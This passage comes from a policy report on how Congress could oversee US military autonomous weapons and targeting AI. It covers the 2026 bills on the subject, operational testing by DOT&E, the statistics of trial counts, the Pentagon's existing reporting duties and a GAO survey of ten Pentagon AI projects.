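Records are a harder problem because the munition destroys itself. It can transmit data until the link fails, but any later record of why it chose a vehicle will probably be lost in the explosion. This design might not meet the HALO Act's requirement for records detailed enough to review an engagement afterwards.

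The HALO Act also bars an unmanned weapon that loses contact from going on to attack targets that an operator has not already selected. But the bill's wording seems to let an operator select a type of target. If so, an operator could choose "radar vehicles" before launch, and the munition could still attack them after losing contact. To prevent that, the bill would have to limit attacks after a lost link to individual vehicles or specific groups that an operator had chosen.

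Such a rule has a military cost. The enemy could disarm the munition by jamming it, and places with heavy jamming are where the Army would most want to use it. Congress may decide that a munition that keeps searching is worth the risk. It can make that choice knowingly if the report is as plain as this one:

> **Human control of the loitering munition (illustration)**
>
> This is an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. Before launch, an operator sets one target type, a search area of up to 400 square kilometres and a flight time of up to 90 minutes. The munition cannot change these settings. A brigade commander approves each launch. With a working radio link, crews stopped 47 of 50 practice attacks on wrong targets. Without the link, nobody can stop the munition. It searches until its time runs out and then crashes in a preset empty area. It keeps no recoverable record of targets it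 selects after the link fails.

### Does software that recommends targets count?

Some of the most consequential military AI sorts through images and signals and proposes targets, but leaves the attack to someone else. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so the Pentagon can treat this software as outside its scope. Even if the software counted as part of a weapon, that weapon would usually be classed as semi-autonomous, because the definition covers weapons that find, identify and prioritise possible targets as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. In either case, the three senior officials would not have to review it.

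This makes sense if the operator has time to decide. An officer who checks 120 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each. If the software proposes 1,200, the officer has 24 seconds for each and may do little more than agree with the software, despite formally selecting every target. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognise when to withhold a decision from a machine instead of deferring to its judgment. A report could give the average time per target and the share of proposals that officers reject. Even better, testers could insert false targets and count how many the officers approve.

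CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, and that the definition should be updated to say so. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update to the current definitions. Language from a House Armed Services subcommittee instead names the software's uses, including "target development" and "engagement recommendation" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). Naming the uses is probably the safest of the three approaches for a funding clause, because the Pentagon could not avoid the clause by arguing that the software is not a weapon.

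Small changes in a definition can move many systems from one class to another. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) follows the directive and covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. The HALO Act uses "identify, select, or engage". Read literally, the "or" would make an ordinary homing missile autonomous, since it engages its target without further help after launch. But the HALO Act also keeps the directive's semi-autonomous class, and the same missile fits that class. The HALO Act mentions AI that recommends targets, but only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so separate targeting software might not be covered.

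Pentagon statements do not settle which decisions require human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, revealed that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing current systems. But the word "critical" leaves the department to decide which decisions need a person.

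### The argument for a flexible standard

The Pentagon has a good reason to resist a single rule for every weapon. A warship under attack by several missiles may have less than a minute to respond, and requiring a person to approve each shot could get the crew killed, while a planner choosing a bridge to bomb may have days. Any fixed level of control would be too strict for the warship or too lax for the bombing. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, called its fundamental approach "sound" before the 2023 revision, according to CSIS.

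Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers of these weapons. Reporting requirements would not resolve that disagreement, which is partly about whether some of the weapons should exist.

A law that covers every weapon has good reason to leave the level of control open, because it needs flexibility. That reason is weak for a report on one finished weapon, since the department already knows the weapon, its mission and its crew. The ship's report could state that the guns fire by themselves and that a sailor can stop them at any time. Details that would help an enemy, such as how a munition responds to jamming, belong in a classified annex.

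### The revision due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the 5 June memorandum that ordered faster procurement, also required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. As of early December, there is no public sign of a revised text. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, so the committees may know more than the public does.

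The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not order the Pentagon to weaken the standard, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment".

It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". On a strict reading, the loitering munition fails this test as soon as it loses its link, because nobody can then monitor it. On a loose reading, it passes if engineers can fix the software after a bad strike. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is clearer because it requires that operators be able to act before the damage becomes unacceptable.

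If Congress ties money to compliance with "Directive 3000.09", the Pentagon could argue that the condition refers to whatever version is in force, and then meet the condition by changing the directive. The HALO Act guards against this for two related documents, the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and its responsible AI plan, by referring to them as they stood on 1 January 2025. A funding clause could do the same by citing the directive of 25 January 2023. "Appropriate" would still be undefined, so writing the six items into the clause itself would be safer.

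## What a report on testing would have to show

The model clause would have the Secretary of the Navy certify that Sandpiper "passed" its operational tests. The office that oversees those tests, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), writes an opinion on how well a weapon works and whether the tests were good enough to tell, but it does not award passes. A secretary could describe a lukewarm opinion as a pass, so the clause needs to describe the required tests in more detail.

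### Testing the design and testing the weapon in use

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still building a system. Sandpiper's engineers would run the boat on calm water, check that its radar finds a buoy at the range the contract specifies, fix what fails and try again. In operational testing, ordinary sailors use the boat as they would in service, in bad weather and heavy harbour traffic, while another team plays the enemy.

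Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. Suppose the contract requires Sandpiper's software to recognise 95% of the small craft in a library of 10,000 photographs. If it recognises 96%, it passes verification. But if every photograph shows a boat in daylight, the software may still fail at night, and only validation would reveal that. AI is especially prone to this problem because it learns from examples, and nobody can tell from its code how it will treat a scene unlike those examples.

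### The existing rule for major weapons

Congress already ties the production of major weapons to operational testing. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. The main steps are:

1. DOT&E approves the test plan in writing, including the money for it.
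2. The testers carry out the plan. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in work they would also do when the weapon is in combat.
3. DOT&E reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. "Effective" means that it can do its mission, and "suitable" covers matters such as reliability and safety.
4. The defence committees receive exactly the same report as the secretary, who may attach comments.
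5. The department may then decide on full production.

The department can lawfully put a weapon into full production even if DOT&E's report finds it ineffective, as long as Congress has received the report. A funding clause could instead require a favourable finding, but that would put more pressure on the people who write the report.

Computer simulation alone does not satisfy the rule. The programme also has to pay for its own tests, which is another reason to exempt testing money from a fence. A companion rule in the U.S. Code requires realistic tests of whether certain systems can survive attack.

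The reporting requirement has a large gap for weapons that the military needs quickly. If the department decides to use a weapon before deciding on full production, DOT&E must report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. A drone from an early batch could therefore be in combat before Congress reads about its tests.

Even a completed test may leave doubt about whether a system works. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons testing fell short included fielding systems before operational testing and testing systems that differed from those fielded. DOT&E could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective, four partly effective and three ineffective. Over the previous nine years, it had found 89 of 167 effective. Eleven systems are too few to show a decline, but the results show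 why Congress should ask for the findings as well as a statement that tests took place.

### Why many AI projects fall outside the rule

Section 4171 covers major programmes, which mostly means expensive ones. An AI project can be cheap and still change how a weapon selects targets. Sandpiper, at $80 million in its first year, might never be large enough to qualify. The rule also blocks full-rate production, a stage that hardly exists for software.

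Many newer programmes use the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for building and fielding prototypes. The statute does not list them among the programmes that need DOT&E's report. DOT&E can choose to oversee them, and in fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more. But Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records a concern among DOT&E staff, not a finding, that the services might use this route to avoid some testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

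### The Coons-Reed testing list

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would close much of this gap (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would give DOT&E twelve testing duties for autonomous weapons and military AI, "regardless of the acquisition pathway". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee used much of the bill in its NDAA and likewise gave DOT&E the job of making sure these systems work as expected.

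The Coons-Reed bill calls for realistic tests "against adaptive adversaries", with repeated cyber tests where relevant. In a test of Sandpiper, a team playing the enemy might disguise attack craft as fishing boats, send false navigation signals and try to break into the control link. Congress should ask how long the team had and whether it could study each result before trying again, because a team that follows a script is not adaptive.

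Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behaviour nobody designed or predicted. They cannot write a checklist for it, but they can vary the conditions, record everything and look for odd actions. Suppose ten Sandpipers each follow a sensible rule to chase the nearest suspicious boat. Two decoys on the same side of the harbour might draw all ten away and leave the entrance open, even though each Sandpiper passed its own tests. A useful report would list such incidents and what the engineers did about them.

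Testing continues after deployment. The service that owns a system must monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests, and a separate part of the bill adds changes in data and use to that list. A new kind of fishing boat in the harbour could confuse Sandpiper, for example. The Navy might set a trigger in advance, such as retesting whenever operators correct more than 5% of Sandpiper's identifications in a month. The bill does not require a numerical trigger, so Congress would have to ask for one.

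The list applies only to systems covered by the bill's general policy, and the bill exempts several categories from that policy. One exemption, which Directive 3000.09 also contains, is for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This exemption could again leave out software that recommends targets, although the bill elsewhere covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" in general.

The secretary can also exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if a review finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects within 30 days. The exemption would also remove the listed testing requirements, including the duty to retest the weapon after changes. This may be a drafting error, since a weapon without constant supervision needs retesting at least as much as one with it.

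### Software that changes every month

Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering must verify a system before development and again before fielding. Each verification lasts three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system counts as verified too.

This works well for hardware, since a senior official should not have to review a boat again just because it has a new engine. But software that changes monthly would go through about 35 further versions in three years, and all of them might rely on the first verification. The bill does not define "substantially similar" or specify who decides what qualifies. It is also unclear whether a variant keeps its parent's expiry date or gets three new years of its own.

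Suppose the Navy retrains Sandpiper's recognition software on 20,000 new images. The boat might start mistaking a harbour pilot's launch for an attack craft, but an official could still reasonably call it a similar variant, because it looks the same and most of its code is unchanged.

The separate testing duties apply regardless of the three-year rule. After the first operational tests, further changes must go through "appropriate" testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. DOT&E decides much of what that testing involves. The bill also calls for tests of each new or revised "operating state", such as searching or attacking. It calls for a new test of the whole system when changes to the "state transition matrix", the set of rules for moving from one state to another, require it. Retraining may change which boats the system attacks without changing the states or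 the rules, so a trigger based on them could miss the most important change.

The model clause for Sandpiper has a similar weakness. It requires tests of the version the Navy intends to deploy, but it doesn't stop the Navy from installing a different version a month after the certification frees the money. Congress could make the certification lapse whenever an update changes how the boat finds or selects targets, until DOT&E reports on the new version. Urgent security repairs would need an exception. For smaller updates, the Navy could rerun a fixed set of simulated trials and check a sample of them on the water.

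### Matching the error rate of trained operators

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) sets a measurable standard. It would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision, but allow waivers for particular systems. One condition for a waiver is that the probability of a result "inconsistent with commander intent" must not exceed the documented error rate of trained operators doing equivalent work under equivalent conditions. Test results must accompany the notice to Congress. If a later change substantially alters the algorithms, targets or surroundings, Congress must be notified within five days.

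This is a clearer standard than "appropriate", but the bill sets no minimum number of trials or confidence level. Testers could stage ten attacks, see no mistakes and report an error rate of zero.

Ten trials without a failure are weak evidence that a weapon is reliable, because it might still fail in a quarter of its attacks. If a system fails in a share *p* of independent trials, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a common standard, the upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large. For ten trials, the exact formula gives 26%.

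The table shows how many trials it takes to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below a given level.

| Failure rate to stay below | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

If the Navy could stage ten encounters a day, 299 trials would take 30 days and 2,995 would take 300. The loitering munition's crews stopped 47 of 50 practice attacks on wrong targets. They missed 6%, but with only 50 trials the true miss rate could be almost 15%.

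Testers have to set the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. Otherwise they could keep testing until they got a lucky run of successes. When engineers change the software after a failure, the count should normally restart, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

A short test can also reject a good weapon. Suppose trained operators make mistakes in 1% of trials and Sandpiper in only 0.5%. The boat would still have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a mistake. A longer test that allows a few mistakes would be fairer, but it would cost more.

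### What the trial count leaves out

The calculation assumes that someone knows the operators' error rate. Suppose trained crews made five mistakes in 500 exercises, a rate of 1%. Their true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Sandpiper would need roughly 920 error-free trials to show that it beats the lower rate and 130 to show that it beats the higher one, and the Navy could choose whichever baseline suited it. For some weapons there may be no baseline, since no crew does the same job as a munition that searches 400 square kilometres by itself. The best remedy is to test crews and the machine in the same scenarios and report both results.

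Trials are rarely independent. Ten runs on one afternoon share the weather, the harbour and perhaps the same target boats, so if one succeeds, the others probably will too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* measures how similar results within a group are. With 300 trials in groups of ten and *r* at 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 300 trials count as about 81 independent ones. If none failed, testers could conclude that the failure rate is below roughly 3.7%, rather than below the 1% that 300 independent trials would support.

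An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. Suppose Sandpiper fails only when a boat carries a certain striped tarpaulin, and one boat in 200 does. Random testing would give a failure rate of 0.5%. Once an enemy learns about the tarpaulin, every attack craft will carry one and Sandpiper will fail every time. No number of random trials protects against that, so the report should also describe how hard a skilled team tried to defeat the system and what the team found.

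Human crews can share a blind spot too, but identical software repeats a mistake exactly. If a hundred Sandpipers met the same misleading scene, all of them might attack the wrong boat. An average error rate does not show this danger. It also counts a missed target the same as an attack on a ferry, unless testers report the two separately.

Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of trials for every update, and the Coons-Reed bill calls for automated tools whenever feasible. But tests in a simulator that leaves out striped tarpaulins will never reveal the fault. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected one programme's overall test plan and one detailed plan because they lacked the resources to validate their simulations. DOT&E also said in its annual report that the department should invest in a credible simulated range for autonomous systems.

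### Who would run the tests

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E to remove work he considered redundant or not required by law. He expected it to save $300 million a year. The office kept 30 of its 126 civilian posts, 106 of which had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Some posts have since returned. GAO lists 45 for January 2026, although its breakdown for May 2025 adds up to only 89 and so seems to omit some of the original 126. The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because of cancellations and mergers. In GAO's breakdown, the four divisions that cover air, naval, land and space weapons went from 62 posts to 28, so there were about four programmes per post before the cuts and six after.

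GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff said they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

The shortage of AI expertise predates the cuts. Months earlier, DOT&E had reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025). In March 2026, DOT&E wrote that measuring the performance and risks of AI systems takes people skilled in software integration and data analysis, and said it would study how the recent reductions had affected expertise across the department.

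Congress is considering new duties for DOT&E, but the Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the secretary to request enough for the office to do its legal duties. In August, members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth that the department was not meeting this requirement. In the same letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), they complained that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. A House proposal for regional test centres (House Armed Services Committee) might add places to test, but it would not replace the analysts.

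If Sandpiper's money depends on a report that DOT&E has no staff to write, the programme stops through no fault of its manager, who then has a strong argument for a waiver. Congress could set aside part of the programme's money for independent testing. It could also let the Navy's own operational testers do the work, so that DOT&E would only have to approve the plan and review the results.

### A faster route for software

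The Pentagon has good reason to change how it tests software. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations, including involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds and getting continual feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had not carried out any of them by then.

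Section 218 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA created an alternative testing pathway. (It is unrelated to section 218 of S. 4784, which covers Navy combat systems.) The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the pathway is for "new warfighting capabilities". According to War on the Rocks, certain software and fast-moving programmes are eligible for the pathway but are not guaranteed use of it.

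Section 211 of S. 4784, in the text published by Bill Sponsor, would amend one subsection of that law, replacing a reference to "software and covered hardware" with one to programmes under the Pentagon's software acquisition pathways. Whether the subsection applied to a system would then depend on how the Pentagon buys it rather than what it is. That could matter for a product such as Sandpiper, which combines a boat with frequently updated software that the Navy might buy separately.

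A faster pathway could suit monthly updates much better than a single large test before production. But whatever testing that pathway allows might satisfy a clause that requires only "testing required by law". Sandpiper's clause requires a named kind of operational test and DOT&E's own report, so the Navy could use a faster pathway only if it still produced both.

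## The reports Congress already requires, and what they have produced

The Pentagon must already give Congress reports and briefings on autonomous weapons and military AI. Congress ordered the main ones in three successive defense acts, and most go to the congressional defense committees.

| Section | Trigger | Deadline | What Congress receives | End of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 (fiscal 2024) | A change to Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after the change | A briefing that describes and explains the change | None stated |
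| 1066 (fiscal 2025) | The calendar | 31 December each year, from 2025 | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, refused, under review or excused from review | 31 December 2029 |
| 1061 (fiscal 2026) | A waiver under the directive | 30 days after the waiver | A written notice of the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | None stated |
| 1533 (fiscal 2026) | Milestones in setting up a system to assess AI models | 30 days after each milestone | A briefing | 31 December 2030 |
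| 1535 (fiscal 2026) | The calendar | 31 January 2027 | A report on preparing for advanced AI | 31 December 2027 |

Sections 251 and 1061 contain no funding condition, so the Pentagon loses no money if it ignores them. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments*, which describes section 1066 as it stood in the final bill, mentions no financial penalty. Basumallik and colleagues also mention none in their analysis of sections 1533 and 1535.

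### Changes to the directive

Section 251 became law in December 2023, eleven months after the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons policy. *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (Vincent, 2023) reported that the Pentagon had still not confirmed whether any weapon had gone through the revised review.

AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) gives the section's full text, which is a single sentence. It requires the secretary to brief the committees only after a change, so they may first hear of a new policy when it is already in force. It does not require the secretary to give them a document. The section also names Directive 3000.09 but no successor. If the Pentagon cancelled the directive and issued a new policy under another number, its lawyers could argue that nobody had modified the directive and that no briefing was due.

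An update issued on 3 September, the last day the White House's June memorandum allowed, would have made the briefing due by 3 October. If the Pentagon has not yet issued the update, the 30-day period for the briefing has not begun, and the Pentagon does not yet have to give the committees anything under section 251.

Before the change, and a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also asked whether adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into such attacks so that allies would close their bases to US forces. A section 251 briefing could omit all this, since the law requires only a description of the change and the reasons for it. Gallego requested a reply by 26 June, but Hegseth had no legal duty to meet that deadline.

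### Approvals and waivers

The annual report under section 1066 must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, with dates, and those that received a waiver. It must also list those still under review and those that officials refused to approve. The fiscal 2026 act extended parts of the report to legal reviews, in which lawyers check whether a weapon complies with the law of war. The second report is due on 31 December 2026.

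A weapon can legally be missing from these lists. If the Navy used the base-defence exemption to skip Sandpiper's senior reviews, no senior official would have approved the boat, refused it or waived its review. Sandpiper might appear on the list while the Navy's lawyers were examining it, then drop off once they had finished. As DefenseScoop describes them, the lists also omit where a weapon is deployed and how it performed in tests.

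AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* is more tightly drafted. Congress put this duty into the permanent U.S. Code, required written notice, and extended the duty to "any successor directive". The notice can still come after the weapon is in use. If the deputy secretary waived Sandpiper's review on 10 January, the Navy could deploy the boat the next day, and the committees might not learn of the waiver until 9 February.

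Section 1061 also does not clearly require the Pentagon to notify Congress again if a waiver outlasts the period in the original notice, such as a six-month waiver that runs for two years. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring a second notice in such cases, along with regular updates on waivers with no end date. They warn that the annual report might also leave out waivers from earlier years.

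### Assessing models and preparing for advanced AI

Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to create a team, led by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), that will write a standard method for assessing AI models. The Pentagon had to create the team by 1 June 2026, which would make the team's first briefing due by about 1 July. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to apply it to the department's major AI systems.

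Congress left the team to decide how well a model must perform. It also defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excluded systems used only for research or testing. Twenty Sandpipers with a total of 100 operators would not meet that threshold, even though their software selects boats to attack. Basumallik and colleagues write that some of the Pentagon's most powerful AI may have few users, and they recommend that Congress ask how the department plans to assess it.

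Under section 1535, the AI Futures Steering Committee must report on how the Pentagon should prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The report must include a strategy with safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision-making". The committee has no staff or budget of its own and is required to meet only once every three months. If it started on time, it may meet only three or four times before the report is due in January. It will then continue for eleven months, but Congress requires nothing further from it.

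### What has reached Congress

Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has met these duties on time. The Congressional Research Service updated its public primer on autonomous weapons in March 2026, nearly three months after the first section 1066 report was due. The primer describes the requirement but does not mention any submitted report. The committees may still have received one, since DefenseScoop's account of the section mentions no requirement to publish it. According to the primer, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them.

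Lawmakers who attend the same briefing can disagree about whether the Pentagon delivered what it owed. The defence act required a classified briefing for the Senate Armed Services Committee on the National Defense Strategy by 15 September 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, Under Secretary Elbridge Colby came without a prepared statement. Senator Rounds complained, "They owe us a report, and we did not get the report." Senator Banks, also a Republican, said Colby had answered all his questions. If funding had depended on "a briefing", the Pentagon could have argued that this one met the condition.

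Figures on how often Pentagon reports reach Congress on time are hard to find. Complaints such as Rounds's don't show how often reports are late, because senators seldom mention the ones that arrive on time. One of the Senate's proposed funding limits for fiscal 2027 is meant to obtain a strategy that Congress required in the fiscal 2023 act, which hints at delays. Congress could provide the figures by publishing a register of when each report was due and when it arrived.

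### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

The best public evidence of how the Pentagon follows its own AI rules is an outside audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the audit in a report on its fiscal 2025 defence bill. CDAO officials told the auditors that the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, an agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and the commands for special operations and cyber operations. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically.

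KJZZ reported that officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. This is partly good news, because a team usually has to look for risks to find them. The other four teams may have found none or may not have looked.

GAO found that four projects' requirements did not align with the responsible AI tenets, six principles from a 2021 memo on matters such as oversight and testing. This could mean that the requirements conflicted with the tenets or, less seriously, that nobody had written the tenets into them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the four officials said no requirements for their project matched the tenets, so they may have meant the less serious case. The GAO director in charge of the review also told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the tenets come from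 a memo and are not a formal instruction.

Three officials were uncertain about monitoring after deployment. Without monitoring, the Navy might not notice operators correcting Sandpiper more and more often, and so would not know to retest the software.

These answers cannot show how common the problems are across the Pentagon, and GAO did not present them that way. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, four out of ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of about 12% to 74%, or roughly 46 to 279 of the 378 projects. The actual survey provides even less basis for an estimate because it took one project from each component, so a small agency counted as much as the Army, and because the officials were describing their own work.

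However, ten cases can be enough to disprove a claim about every project. If the Secretary of Defense certified that every AI project had requirements in line with the tenets, one accurate "no" from a project official would prove the certification false.

According to Bot Mutiny, the survey also found that nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. But the central office that helps projects apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials there told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times reported that a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that four components had problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased.

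The Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan has 29 unfinished actions, but that count is a poor measure of how much work remains, because appointing an official to lead the effort can count the same as building a testing tool. The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. GAO notes that Hegseth's January strategy calls for responsible AI to use models free of supplier rules that may limit lawful military uses. A statement that a weapon follows responsible AI practice could therefore mean something different now than it did in 2022.

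### Who can check a report

GAO can survey officials, examine documents and publish what it finds, but it works slowly. This audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, long enough for software updated monthly to go through about 25 versions. GAO also cannot force the Pentagon to act. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce, and recommendations on that subject were still open in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry them out.

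The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates from inside the department, has evaluated how the CDAO's office governs and buys AI. In that evaluation, a recommendation counts as "resolved" when managers agree to carry it out or propose a suitable fix, and as "closed" only when the inspector general has verified the work. A funding clause should make the same distinction and not release money on agreement alone. The Pentagon agreed to both of GAO's October recommendations, on the council's charter and on staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. That was only eight days after publication, so the delay means little yet.

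Committee staff can move faster. If the budget request included money to produce Sandpiper but the boat was missing from the section 1066 lists, a staff member could ask which exemption the Navy had used and request the written determination. Staff with the right clearances can also read a classified annex. But committee staff have many programmes to follow and depend heavily on what the department gives them.

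Checking these reports is worthwhile even when nobody suspects a lie. GAO examined the AI inventories of civilian agencies in 2023 and found that only five of 20 gave comprehensive information on each use, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports*. Some listed the same use twice, and two included technology that was not AI. The agencies blamed staff errors and differing interpretations of the instructions. GAO also found in 2022 that the Pentagon's early inventory left out classified activities. A list of approved weapons could have gaps for the same ordinary reasons.

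### What the public does not see

Section 1061 requires an unclassified notice but lets the secretary add a classified annex whenever he considers it necessary. The annual report under section 1066 may also have one. The unclassified part of a waiver notice might describe "an unmanned maritime system" that the Navy needs urgently for about a year, while the annex identifies the system as Sandpiper and gives its location and targets. Members of Congress could then question the Navy about Sandpiper in a closed hearing, but outside engineers who knew of a flaw in its software would not realise that the notice was about Sandpiper.

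The public can also lose access to unclassified reports. After DOT&E removed its annual reports from its public website, readers needed a Defense Department access card to open them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, because facts that are harmless on their own can expose a weakness when combined. But some of these reports had been public for years, so adversaries may already have copies. Defense News also notes that the office is legally required to publish the annual reports.

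Congress could reduce the conflict between secrecy and public oversight by requiring the Pentagon to publish how many weapons it approved, refused and excused from review each year. An enemy would learn little about any one weapon from these totals, but the public could see whether waivers were becoming routine.

### Whether reports become a paper exercise

Basumallik and colleagues worry that the AI Futures Steering Committee could become a box-checking exercise. Its busy senior members may leave the work to subordinates, who write a report that satisfies the law but puts off the difficult disagreements. The Pentagon is also turning to AI to draft its reports to Congress, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. AI can produce fifty fluent pages on human control in minutes, so a long, polished report is no longer a sign that anyone examined the weapon.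 An AI draft does no harm if officials check its facts, but Congress would need evidence that they did, such as the test data behind each figure.

Even a perfunctory report gives auditors something to check later. GAO could count 29 actions as unfinished only because the Pentagon had listed 64 in 2022. Similarly, if a notice gives a waiver's expected length as six months, committee staff can ask in month seven why the waiver is still in force.

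A named signer gives Congress a person to question when a report turns out to be wrong. That could help with a problem that Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, raised at a May 2025 hearing on the Pentagon's AI work. According to Military Times, he said the department has plenty of senior officials but often "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". Sections 251 and 1061 partly solve this by making the Secretary of Defense responsible, but neither requires the secretary's signature, and a briefing under section 251 need not leave a written record. Congress could amend section 251 to require a signed explanation, with the old and new texts of the directive attached.

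## The 2026 bills compared

The Pentagon would lose no money by ignoring most of its existing duties to report on autonomous weapons. Members of Congress proposed many new duties in 2026, but of six bills and two amendments on military AI, only one amendment would cut off money if the Pentagon didn't comply. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed that amendment, and the House seems never to have voted on it.

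The Coons-Reed bill (S. 4707) has had the most influence, because the Senate Armed Services Committee used much of it in its NDAA (S. 4784). The other Senate bills are Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113), Adam Schiff's HALO Act (S. 4697), Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) and Mark Kelly's Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026 (S. 4682), which would keep some autonomous weapons out of service until DOT&E certifies them.

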